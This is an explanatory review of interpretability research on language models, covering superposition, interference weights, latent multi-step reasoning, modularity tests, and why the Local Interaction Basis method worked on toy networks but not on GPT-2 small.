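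This is good evidence of superposition in the output matrix, where a model must fit tens of thousands of tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. It is much weaker evidence for the layers where most of the computation happens, which Liu and colleagues did not measure. The link to scaling is also uncertain. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) notes that several theories predict that loss follows a power law in width, so the fit does not show that superposition is the cause. And in Guo and colleagues' toy model, the 1/m relationship appears only once the network is wide enough to represent every feature.

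*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial view of the middle layers. The researchers searched for individual neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. The models came from the same four families and had up to 30 billion parameters.

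The number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many matched ones, so their share would fall to about a fifth of what it was. The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective. A method that interprets single neurons may therefore find more readable neurons in a larger model but cover a smaller fraction of the network. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming superposition, but their measurements do not rule out features that are merely misaligned with neurons.

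### Superposition in the weights

To explain a network, a researcher needs to find the right features and learn how they affect one another. In a transformer, one component writes to the residual stream and another reads from it, so no single stored number connects a feature in the first to a feature in the second. Researchers instead multiply the matrices along the path to get a *virtual weight*, which gives the direct effect of one feature on the other.

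In the example with two features in one dimension, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW:

| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −1 |
| From feature 2 | −1 | 1 |

The task requires the two 1s. A reader might take the two −1s to mean that each feature suppresses the other, but the features are independent and the task requires no connection between them. Replacing the −1s with zeros would make the outputs correct even when both features are active. That change is impossible with only one dimension, because any W that keeps both 1s also produces a 1 or −1 in the other two places.

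The −1s are *interference weights*, useless or harmful connections that exist only because features share dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two definitions in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The first defines interference as the difference between the network's virtual weights and the ideal weights it would have without superposition. The second is based on how much the loss changes when each virtual weight is removed in turn.

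The toy model was first trained on 100 features in 20 dimensions. This gives 10,000 virtual weights, of which the task needs only the 100 that connect each feature to itself. When a second copy was trained from another random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing copies could therefore help to identify interference, but, as Trott noted, most large models don't come with copies trained from other seeds.

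The useful weights in this model were also easy to recognise by size, so Olah and colleagues built a harder case, in which a network had to approximate a random pattern of connections among 128 features using 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate the two. They had seen a similar overlap in an earlier one-layer language model. They describe all these results as very preliminary.

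Even a perfect list of useful connections would not always assign each of a network's weights to one job. If a network must double two features that share a dimension in opposite directions, a single weight of 2 doubles both. This sharing complicates methods that try to write a network's weights as a sum of separate parts, one for each job.

It is also unclear whether an explanation can safely leave out interference weights. They are real connections, and an attacker might exploit them. As superposition formed in the original toy model, small, deliberately chosen changes to the input became more than three times as damaging. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, or at least give them less attention, but say they are not fully convinced.

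### Interference in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. This research model has 2.9 million parameters, far fewer than any production model. To get more readable units than the MLP's neurons, they trained a transcoder, a sparse replacement for the MLP, with 4,096 features. They then calculated the virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in total.

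One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and none of them ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position favours "Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high.

The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output scores is for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Such a large weight is hard to explain except as a by-product of squeezing many connections through 256 dimensions. This case is especially convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so it does not depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

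Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. They estimate it as

½ E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, Var_p is the variance of those contributions weighted by the model's output probabilities, and E is the average over the training text. The formula uses variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

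The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths almost always outweigh it. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations. But size is sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights correctly point to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters.

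Large weights can also cancel one another. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position information reaches it both directly and through attention, and the two contributions sum to a nearly constant value. A researcher who read only one set of weights would wrongly conclude that position controls the feature.

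The model's most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weights were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness alone could not separate them.

Many virtual weights could be removed with little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the model assigned roughly 1% less probability to the correct token, on a geometric average. Removing 85% raised it by just under 0.1 nats, which corresponds to roughly 10% less probability at most. But performance was much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

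The remaining weights are still too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Counting only the statistically clear cases still left tens of percent, which implies tens of millions of helpful virtual weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate ignores how weights interact when many are removed at once.

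This is a serious obstacle to reading a network like a computer program. A large connection may have no useful function, and finding that out requires measuring its effects across a large amount of text. Even without the useless connections, there are more items to interpret than the original network had parameters. Both scores also take a lot of computation in larger models. A model with 10 million features would have 100 trillion possible pairs, before counting separate paths between them.

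The evidence of interference weights in a production model is only indirect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights whose two features were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested these were interference weights but did not test the weights' effect on the loss.

Turner and colleagues attribute the large number of helpful weights to the basis they used rather than to the model. Individual tokens may be the wrong units if the model works with broader categories, such as languages or parts of speech. A single connection between two categories would then appear as thousands of connections between tokens. Some of the transcoder's features were also polysemantic, and the attention heads may be too. A better basis might leave a short list of useful connections, but Turner and colleagues have not found one, even for a one-layer model.

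## Do language models divide their computation into steps?

Large language models break some tasks into steps, even though superposition and the way they are trained might suggest otherwise. On these tasks, researchers can find the intermediate answer inside the model, and changing it changes the output. On other tasks that look just as divisible into steps, they find no sign of an intermediate answer.

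### Reading the middle of a two-step task

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested language models on 18 tasks of the form y = g(f(x)). In one, x is an English word, f gives its antonym and g translates the antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, x is a film, f gives its director and g gives the director's birth year (*Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942). Other tasks were to name the capital of the country a landmark is in, or to add 100 to a number and double the result.

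Each prompt contained ten solved examples that gave only x and y, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The prompts did not name f or g, because naming them might have pushed the model towards computing the intermediate step.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for that step with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix after an earlier layer instead of the last one. This shows how the model would rank words if it had to answer at that point. If "authentic" ranks high in the middle layers and "auténtico" only later, the model has probably found the antonym before translating it. They scored each word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top word and 1/10 for the tenth.

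Khandelwal and Pavlick's most detailed results come from Llama 3 3B, a small open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. On the antonym task, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word. On the film task, the director never showed up clearly, even when the model gave the right year. They call the first mechanism compositional and the second direct. The form of the task does not determine which mechanism appears. "Add 10 and double" and "add 100 and double" have the same structure but differed in whether an intermediate number was readable.

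Individual examples also split into two groups. The intermediate's best score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples, and in 77% to 85% of examples in four other models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The scale exaggerates this split because only words ranked third to tenth score between those cutoffs. Still, nearly every antonym example was compositional and nearly every film example was direct, while examples of adding 100 and doubling were spread more evenly.

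Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the model had a readable intermediate result (r² = 0.22 across tasks). The model often answered correctly without one and sometimes answered incorrectly despite having one.

### Why some tasks may not need the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick's explanation concerns the geometry of the model's vocabulary. Every input token has an *embedding*, the list of numbers the model starts from, and every output token has a direction in the output matrix. Suppose adding one fixed vector to any film's embedding gives a result near the direction for its director's birth year. The model could then get from the film to the birth year without representing the director.

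For each task, they fitted the best such vector on 100 examples and measured how well it worked on the rest. Twelve tasks had enough correct answers to include. The better the vector worked on a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate. This relationship accounted for about two thirds of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). In the four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

This relationship is strong, but it is based on twelve tasks and does not show that the model adds the vector. It fell to r² = 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick detected intermediates with a *patchscope* instead, which copies an internal state into a different prompt and decodes it from the model's continuation. The type of answer may also matter. If all birth years have similar output directions, one vector could fit them fairly well while carrying little information about which film goes with which year.

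### Is a step that nobody can read absent?

A word that can be read from a model's internal state may play no part in the computation, so Khandelwal and Pavlick ran an intervention test. Suppose Llama 3 3B is finding the German antonym of one word in run A and the Spanish antonym of another word in run B. The test copies the internal state from run A where the English antonym is most readable and pastes it into run B. If that state contains the English antonym and later layers can still translate it, run B should shift towards the Spanish translation of run A's antonym, which neither run would normally produce.

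The shift was modest. On average, the score of run B's original answer fell by 0.95 and the score of the predicted mixture rose by 0.20. The score of run A's German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the pasted state also carried either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. The effects were smaller on tasks about companies and their products. In arithmetic, pasting mostly transferred the other run's finished answer, which is not evidence of a reusable intermediate result.

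They also pasted states into runs where the logit lens showed no readable intermediate. On the company tasks, this had smaller effects than pasting into runs with a readable intermediate, so the logit lens seems to detect a real difference in how the model computes. But they tested only one typical layer and position, so they cannot rule out an intermediate stored elsewhere or in another form.

The logit lens may miss some intermediates because it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, corrects for this with a *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, average this over a thousand prompts, and use the result to convert between the two sets of coordinates. In the production model Claude Sonnet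 4.5, this revealed meaningful words in layers where the logit lens gives unreadable output, although roughly the first third of the layers remained noisy. Khandelwal and Pavlick ran their experiments before this tool existed, and repeating them with it might show that some "direct" cases are compositional.

The other reason is that Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token of each intermediate. For Martin Scorsese that might be just "Martin", while many antonyms are a single token, so the intermediates in the film task were harder to detect. The standard Jacobian lens is also limited to single tokens.

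On the other hand, the step may be absent because the model has memorised the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If training texts often mention her together with the United States, a model can answer correctly without finding the year. They therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. A film and its director's birth year could easily appear in the same text, so memorisation could explain the film result too.

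Even when an intermediate is readable, it may not appear before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used patchscopes on questions that chain up to four facts, in two research-scale models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They compared the layer where the first intermediate became readable at the question's subject with the layer where the answer became readable at the question's last token. On two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the intermediate appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer appeared first, at layer 4.2, and the intermediate at layer 5.6.

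Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. An answer that can be read from an early layer might therefore be only one of several candidates, before later layers have selected one. Either way, their result is a reason not to treat the order of layers as the order of steps, especially on longer chains.

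### Knowing both steps but failing the whole

If a model had separate modules for f and g and could connect them freely, it should usually manage g(f(x)) whenever it can do both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often this fails. The *compositionality gap* is the share of examples on which a model gets the whole task wrong, out of those on which it gets each step right. In Llama 3 3B, it ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. They also compared models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each:

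| Model | Reasons before answering? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | No | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | No | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | No | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | No | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 31% |
| GPT-4o | No | 49% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 18% |

OLMo 2 is a family of open research models, while the DeepSeek and OpenAI models were all in public use. The gap shrank less and less as models grew, and not at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Part of the gap probably exists because the models had to work out a two-step task from examples alone. When the prompt stated the task ("Add 100, multiply by 2"), the gap narrowed faster with size.

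A model can also learn f and g in parts that do not connect, much as a small network can learn two separate adders. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so if it finds f(x) only in a late layer, the earlier layers that could apply g have already run. Liu and colleagues review earlier experiments that support this explanation. In those experiments, copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one improved performance on questions that need both steps.

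Finetuning a model on invented facts gives a cleaner test, because the model cannot have seen the combined answer before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but not with another invented fact. Memorisation cannot explain the successes, so the models must be able to combine facts internally, though not every pair they have learned.

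Newer production models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Greenblatt chose questions that made guessing and memorisation difficult, and had the models answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-step questions right.

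Part of this came from padding the prompt with the numbers from 1 to 300, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%. The padding contains no useful information, so the model probably uses the extra token positions for computation. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and notes a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its scores. These behavioural tests do not show where in the model the steps take place, but pure memorisation is unlikely to explain a 60% score on questions of this kind.

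### Separating functions instead of steps

A model might keep two functions separate even if it does not run them one after the other. Saha and colleagues test for this separation with double dissociation, and they define modularity at three levels. At the *unit level*, the researcher can only sort neurons into groups. At the *orthogonal level*, the researcher can first rotate the basis, which preserves all lengths and angles. At the *linear level*, the researcher can also stretch and skew the basis within limits, so the directions for the two functions need not be at right angles. Each level includes the one before it.

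At each level, they remove the part assigned to one task and measure the loss of accuracy on that task (T) and on the other task (S, for side damage). They then do the same for the second task. The dissociation index is

max(0, min(T₁, T₂) − max(S₁, S₂)),

so it is high only if both removals hit their target and do little other harm.

In one experiment, recurrent networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour and had to report one of them. Removing the motion directions cut accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8% and on colour from 87.2% to 83.6%. Removing the colour directions cut accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger side damage (0.036) from the smaller intended loss (0.314) gives an index of about 0.28. These networks scored close to zero at both the unit and the orthogonal level, so only a linear map separated the two functions.

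The tanh networks trained on eleven tasks were easier to separate because a rotation was enough. Softplus networks, which were already modular at the unit level, scored 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a linear map.

A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network does not have. To check, Saha and colleagues tried random maps with the same amount of stretching on the motion and colour networks, and maps fitted to shuffled answers. The random maps scored about 0.001 and the shuffled-answer maps about 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the real maps, so the separation reflects something in the networks.

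The separation is also incomplete. Removing the directions that belonged to neither function cut accuracy to about 72% on both motion and colour, so the two functions rely on some of the same directions. When one task contained another, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, the index never exceeded 0.06. This limits what the test can reveal about steps, because computing g(f(x)) step by step includes computing f(x). Damage to f should therefore harm both computations, so even a perfectly modular network should score low.

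Saha and colleagues ran only the retrieval test on language models, although their abstract says that grammar and meaning separate "under subspace ablation". A score of 0 means the "grammar" and "meaning" directions were equally good at finding matching sentences, and 1 means the wrong set never found a match. In GPT-2 XL, sorting neurons gave 0.00 for both grammar and meaning. A rotation gave 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and a linear map gave 0.95 and 0.79.

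These results show that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues list behavioural tests of this kind as a next step for the vision and language models.

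The method also requires researchers to name both functions in advance and supply examples that vary one while holding the other fixed, so it can confirm a suspected division but cannot identify a model's unknown parts. Khandelwal and Pavlick's approach is similarly limited because it searches for expected intermediate results and would miss an algorithm that uses different ones.

### Groups of neurons in pretrained models

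In an earlier study, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for modules among neurons without changing the basis. They examined two older Google research models, the dense model T5 and the Switch Transformer, which has separate experts built in. They divided T5's neurons into expert-like groups with an existing method based on correlations between neurons. They then measured how well each neuron predicted the answers to 576 narrow problems, such as distinguishing two senses of a word or recognising a true fact.

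Neurons good at the same kind of problem tended to fall into the same groups. For language tasks such as judging sentiment, 12% of T5's groups contained significantly more of the best neurons than chance would predict, compared with 0.7% of randomly formed groups. Adding noise to about 3% of the groups, chosen for their importance to several tasks, reduced T5 to random guessing. Above a certain noise level, disturbing whole groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons, which suggests that neurons in a group work together.

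These groups are not modules that can be removed without harming other functions. Zhang and colleagues chose them for their combined value across tasks, and disturbing them also harmed performance on tasks that were not used to choose them. Some neurons were useful for both recalling facts and performing language tasks. The study is good evidence of specialisation, but it did not test for a double dissociation.

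More recent work suggests that individual neurons can be more useful than one might expect from superposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that the public has used but is far smaller than the leading production models. One task was to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They held every MLP neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also did the reverse, holding only the circuit's neurons at their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

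About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Reaching those scores took about as many features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to provide a cleaner basis than neurons.

Two changes made the neurons competitive. Earlier comparisons measured an MLP's output after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activation before this mixing, which made circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also used a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, which temporarily treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear.

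They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These interventions provide causal evidence of an intermediate step without relying on transcoders, whose circuits can hide such steps.

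The result does not show that the neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron that matters on this question may do something unrelated on another. One neuron in the "say Austin" group, for example, responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are a hand-picked minority of those that mattered, and changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Connections were less sparse than neurons. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference.

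### What "entangled" can fairly mean

It is fair to call a language model entangled at the level of neurons, but its functions may still be separable in another basis. In small research models, information about grammar is at least partly separable from information about meaning. Language models can also work in steps. For example, Llama 3.1 8B uses something like "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin".

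The harder problem for interpretability is that a language model may compute the expected step on one task but not on another. If a method fails to find f(x) in a toy network built to compute g(f(x)), researchers know that the method missed it. If the method fails to find f(x) in a language model, they have no ground truth for checking whether the method missed it or the model never computed it.

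## Why did a method that worked on small networks fail on GPT-2?

In 2024, a team led by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried an interpretability method on two toy networks and two small language models. The team wanted the method to find a good basis for a network's activations without using any knowledge of the task. One of the toy tasks was modular addition, which other researchers had studied in detail, so the team could check its results against a known algorithm. The method had some success on the toy networks but found almost nothing readable in GPT-2 small.

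### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and started to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy *grokking*.

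By then the network was treating numbers as positions on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

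For 10 and 3, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which are the values for 30°.

The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. On the twelve-hour clock, the hours next to the right answer score 0.87. With 113 positions, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, a margin of only 0.002. The network therefore uses several circles, with a different step size on each. If the clock had a second circle on which each hour was a step of 150°, the hours next to the right answer would score −0.87 there, which would cancel their 0.87 on the first circle. The right answer would then total 2, and the best wrong answer would total 1.

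The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five such circles, each with its own frequency. For 433 of its 512 MLP neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, but all the groups contribute to the same answer, like the voting groups in the network trained on addition modulo 59. Nanda and colleagues found this largely by hand and warned that larger models, with more and bigger circuits, would need automated methods.

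Similar networks may combine the two numbers differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described an algorithm that takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 9 and 4, lie on the same line through the centre. The network can compute the answer from the line, or "pizza slice", that contains the midpoint. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

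Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since revised this account too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they compared hundreds of trained networks and concluded that "clock" and "pizza" networks use essentially the same representation. When they reanalysed one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks, they found the filled disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. They argue that the pure clock does not arise in practice. Their revision keeps the sines, cosines and frequencies but changes the explanation of how the network combines the two numbers.

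All these explanations depend on choosing the right basis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) concerns a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks using the frequencies that suit addition, found that nearly all of them were in use, and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. But multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. This gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as does 3 × 4 = 12. Analysed in terms of these exponents, the network's neurons separate cleanly by frequency. Mathematicians already knew the right basis for multiplication, but nobody knows the equivalent for language.

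### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to calculate a basis from the network itself. The reasoning comes from a companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, so some of what a researcher sees in them has no effect on the computation. A basis that leaves this part out should be easier to interpret.

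The companion paper also gives a reason to expect modules. If two modules do not interact, harmless changes to the weights of one remain harmless whatever happens in the other. Modular networks should therefore have more harmless variations, and training tends to favour solutions that have many. The paper concedes that this argument could fail if non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, as described in the experiments with noise.

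The method first finds the *principal components* of each layer's activations. The activations form a cloud of points, one for each input (or each token, in a language model). Principal components are perpendicular directions through this cloud, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The method drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest so that the activations vary equally along each.

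It then looks at the next layer. The *Jacobian* is a table showing how much each feature in the next layer changes when the activations in the current layer change slightly. Suppose three directions remain, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the next layer computes 3(h₁ + h₂) and h₁ − h₂. The Jacobian is:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(h₁ + h₂) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

h₃ does not affect the next layer, so the method drops it, even if it varied a great deal before the rescaling. The method then rotates the basis to line up with the table's *singular vectors*, which here point along h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. This reduces the connections between the two layers from four to two, because each feature in the next layer depends on only one direction.

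In a real network, the Jacobian varies with the input, so the method stacks the Jacobians from many inputs and finds one set of singular vectors for them all. It works backwards from the last layer because each layer's basis depends on the basis of the layer after it.

The result is an *interaction graph*, in which each direction is a node and each line shows how strongly one direction affects another in the next layer. To measure these effects, Bushnaq and colleagues scale a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, add up the effect along the way and average over the data. A standard clustering algorithm then searches the graph for modules.

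The new basis cannot have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so the method can undo a rotation that has spread features over many neurons, but it cannot separate features in superposition. The team chose this limit deliberately. According to Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis*, a forum post about the two papers, they wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and try a different approach from other researchers.

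### Results on the toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers on addition modulo 113, each from a different random seed, and compared their basis with ordinary principal components. The new basis was better at leaving out irrelevant directions, meaning those that received input but had no visible effect on later layers. They inspected the first 25 directions between the attention and MLP layers of each network and found, across all five networks, about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components and 3 in the new basis. Near the output, the principal components included many irrelevant directions and the new basis included none.

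The new basis's directions were not clearly easier to interpret. In each of five networks, the team took the ten most important directions in each layer and counted those for which a single frequency term explained at least 90% of the variation. The new basis had fewer such directions in one network (14 against 16), the same number in three, and more in the fifth (13 against 5). The fifth network accounted for all of its average advantage.

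The team also removed the weakest connections until accuracy fell below 99.9%. The new basis needed fewer connections than principal components did across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three.

The search for modules was less successful. In one network, the modules mostly matched the different frequencies, as expected from Nanda and colleagues' analysis. But the team had picked this network because it was the simplest of the five, and had adjusted a setting of the clustering algorithm for it. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the team concluded that the search was unreliable.

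The second toy test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which the team split into five animal and five vehicle classes. They trained five MLPs, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. These networks classified 46.6% to 48.4% of the test images correctly, not much more than the 41% a simple linear classifier achieves, so they probably relied on crude cues such as colour and brightness.

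Here the new basis needed fewer connections than principal components in every layer of every network, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. In each layer, including the input pixels, a single direction in the new basis also distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions.

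The true category explained only 54% of the variation along the animal–vehicle direction, so the rest could have been noise or served a second function. The team tested this by setting each image's activation along the direction to the average for its true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. If the direction served another important function, overwriting it would probably have lowered accuracy. The gain is less surprising, because the intervention gave the network part of the answer. The original network put about 12% of images in the wrong category, so a perfect correction could have added at most about 12 percentage points.

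### Results on the language models

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and about 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings. It is far smaller than any current production model. The method ran on it, which is the weakest test of transfer, but the output was mostly unreadable.

The first four directions were an exception. They tracked a token's position in the text, which explained around 97% of their variation. One marked the first token, another increased steadily along the text, and the other two rose and fell in waves. Principal components gave very similar results, so even this success owed little to the second step of the method.

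The other directions the team examined were hard to interpret. Direction 105 in the sixth block responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to text that did not fit this description. Direction 109 responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card. That description did not predict which texts would produce a moderate response, so it was probably wrong. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples could easily have accepted it.

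The interaction graph was also hard to read. The team could remove between 80% and 95% of the connections across attention and MLP layers before the loss rose by 0.1, or about 10% less probability for the correct token. With 768 directions on each side of a layer, even 5% of the possible connections is almost 30,000, while the CIFAR-10 networks needed 25 connections. Principal components did nearly as well as the method on GPT-2, and the clustering algorithm found no evidence of modules.

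The other language model, TinyStories-1M, has 1 million parameters and was built to write simple children's stories. The new basis consistently needed fewer connections than principal components in both its attention and MLP layers, but the team still found no modules or interpretable features of language.

### Why did the results get worse?

Bushnaq and colleagues think the most likely reason is their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The toy networks had more dimensions than their tasks required. In the addition network, five frequencies need only ten dimensions, one for each sine and cosine, and the residual stream has 128. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so just one feature for each token's identity would mean about 65 features per dimension.

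The readable directions fit this explanation. Every token has a position, so position is always relevant, while most facts about words matter only occasionally. In the toy models of superposition, features that were often active tended to get their own dimensions, and rarer features tended to share them. But the team did not test the explanation directly, as it could have done, for example, by applying the method to a toy network known to have superposition.

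A shortage of data may also have contributed. The team calculated the Jacobians from 500 sequences of text (about 512,000 tokens) for GPT-2 small and 50,000 sequences (about 10 million tokens) for TinyStories-1M. The larger sample may be why the new basis did better on TinyStories-1M, but that model is also much smaller and its text is simpler, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sample size. The team did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data. They expected that even an improvement like the one on TinyStories-1M would leave the graph too dense to be useful.

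The second step may also have a mathematical weakness, because singular vectors separate directions well only when they differ in strength. If the next layer in the earlier example computed h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ with equal weight, the two singular values would be equal. Every rotation of h₁ and h₂ would then fit equally well, and the method could return the original basis with all four connections. A language model may have many features of similar average importance, especially if each matters on only a small share of texts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that their basis always gives the fewest connections.

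A commenter on the forum post suggested that the Jacobian might miss connections through attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its inputs has almost no effect, even if a large change would matter. Someone replying for the team doubted this explanation, because measuring effects along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results.

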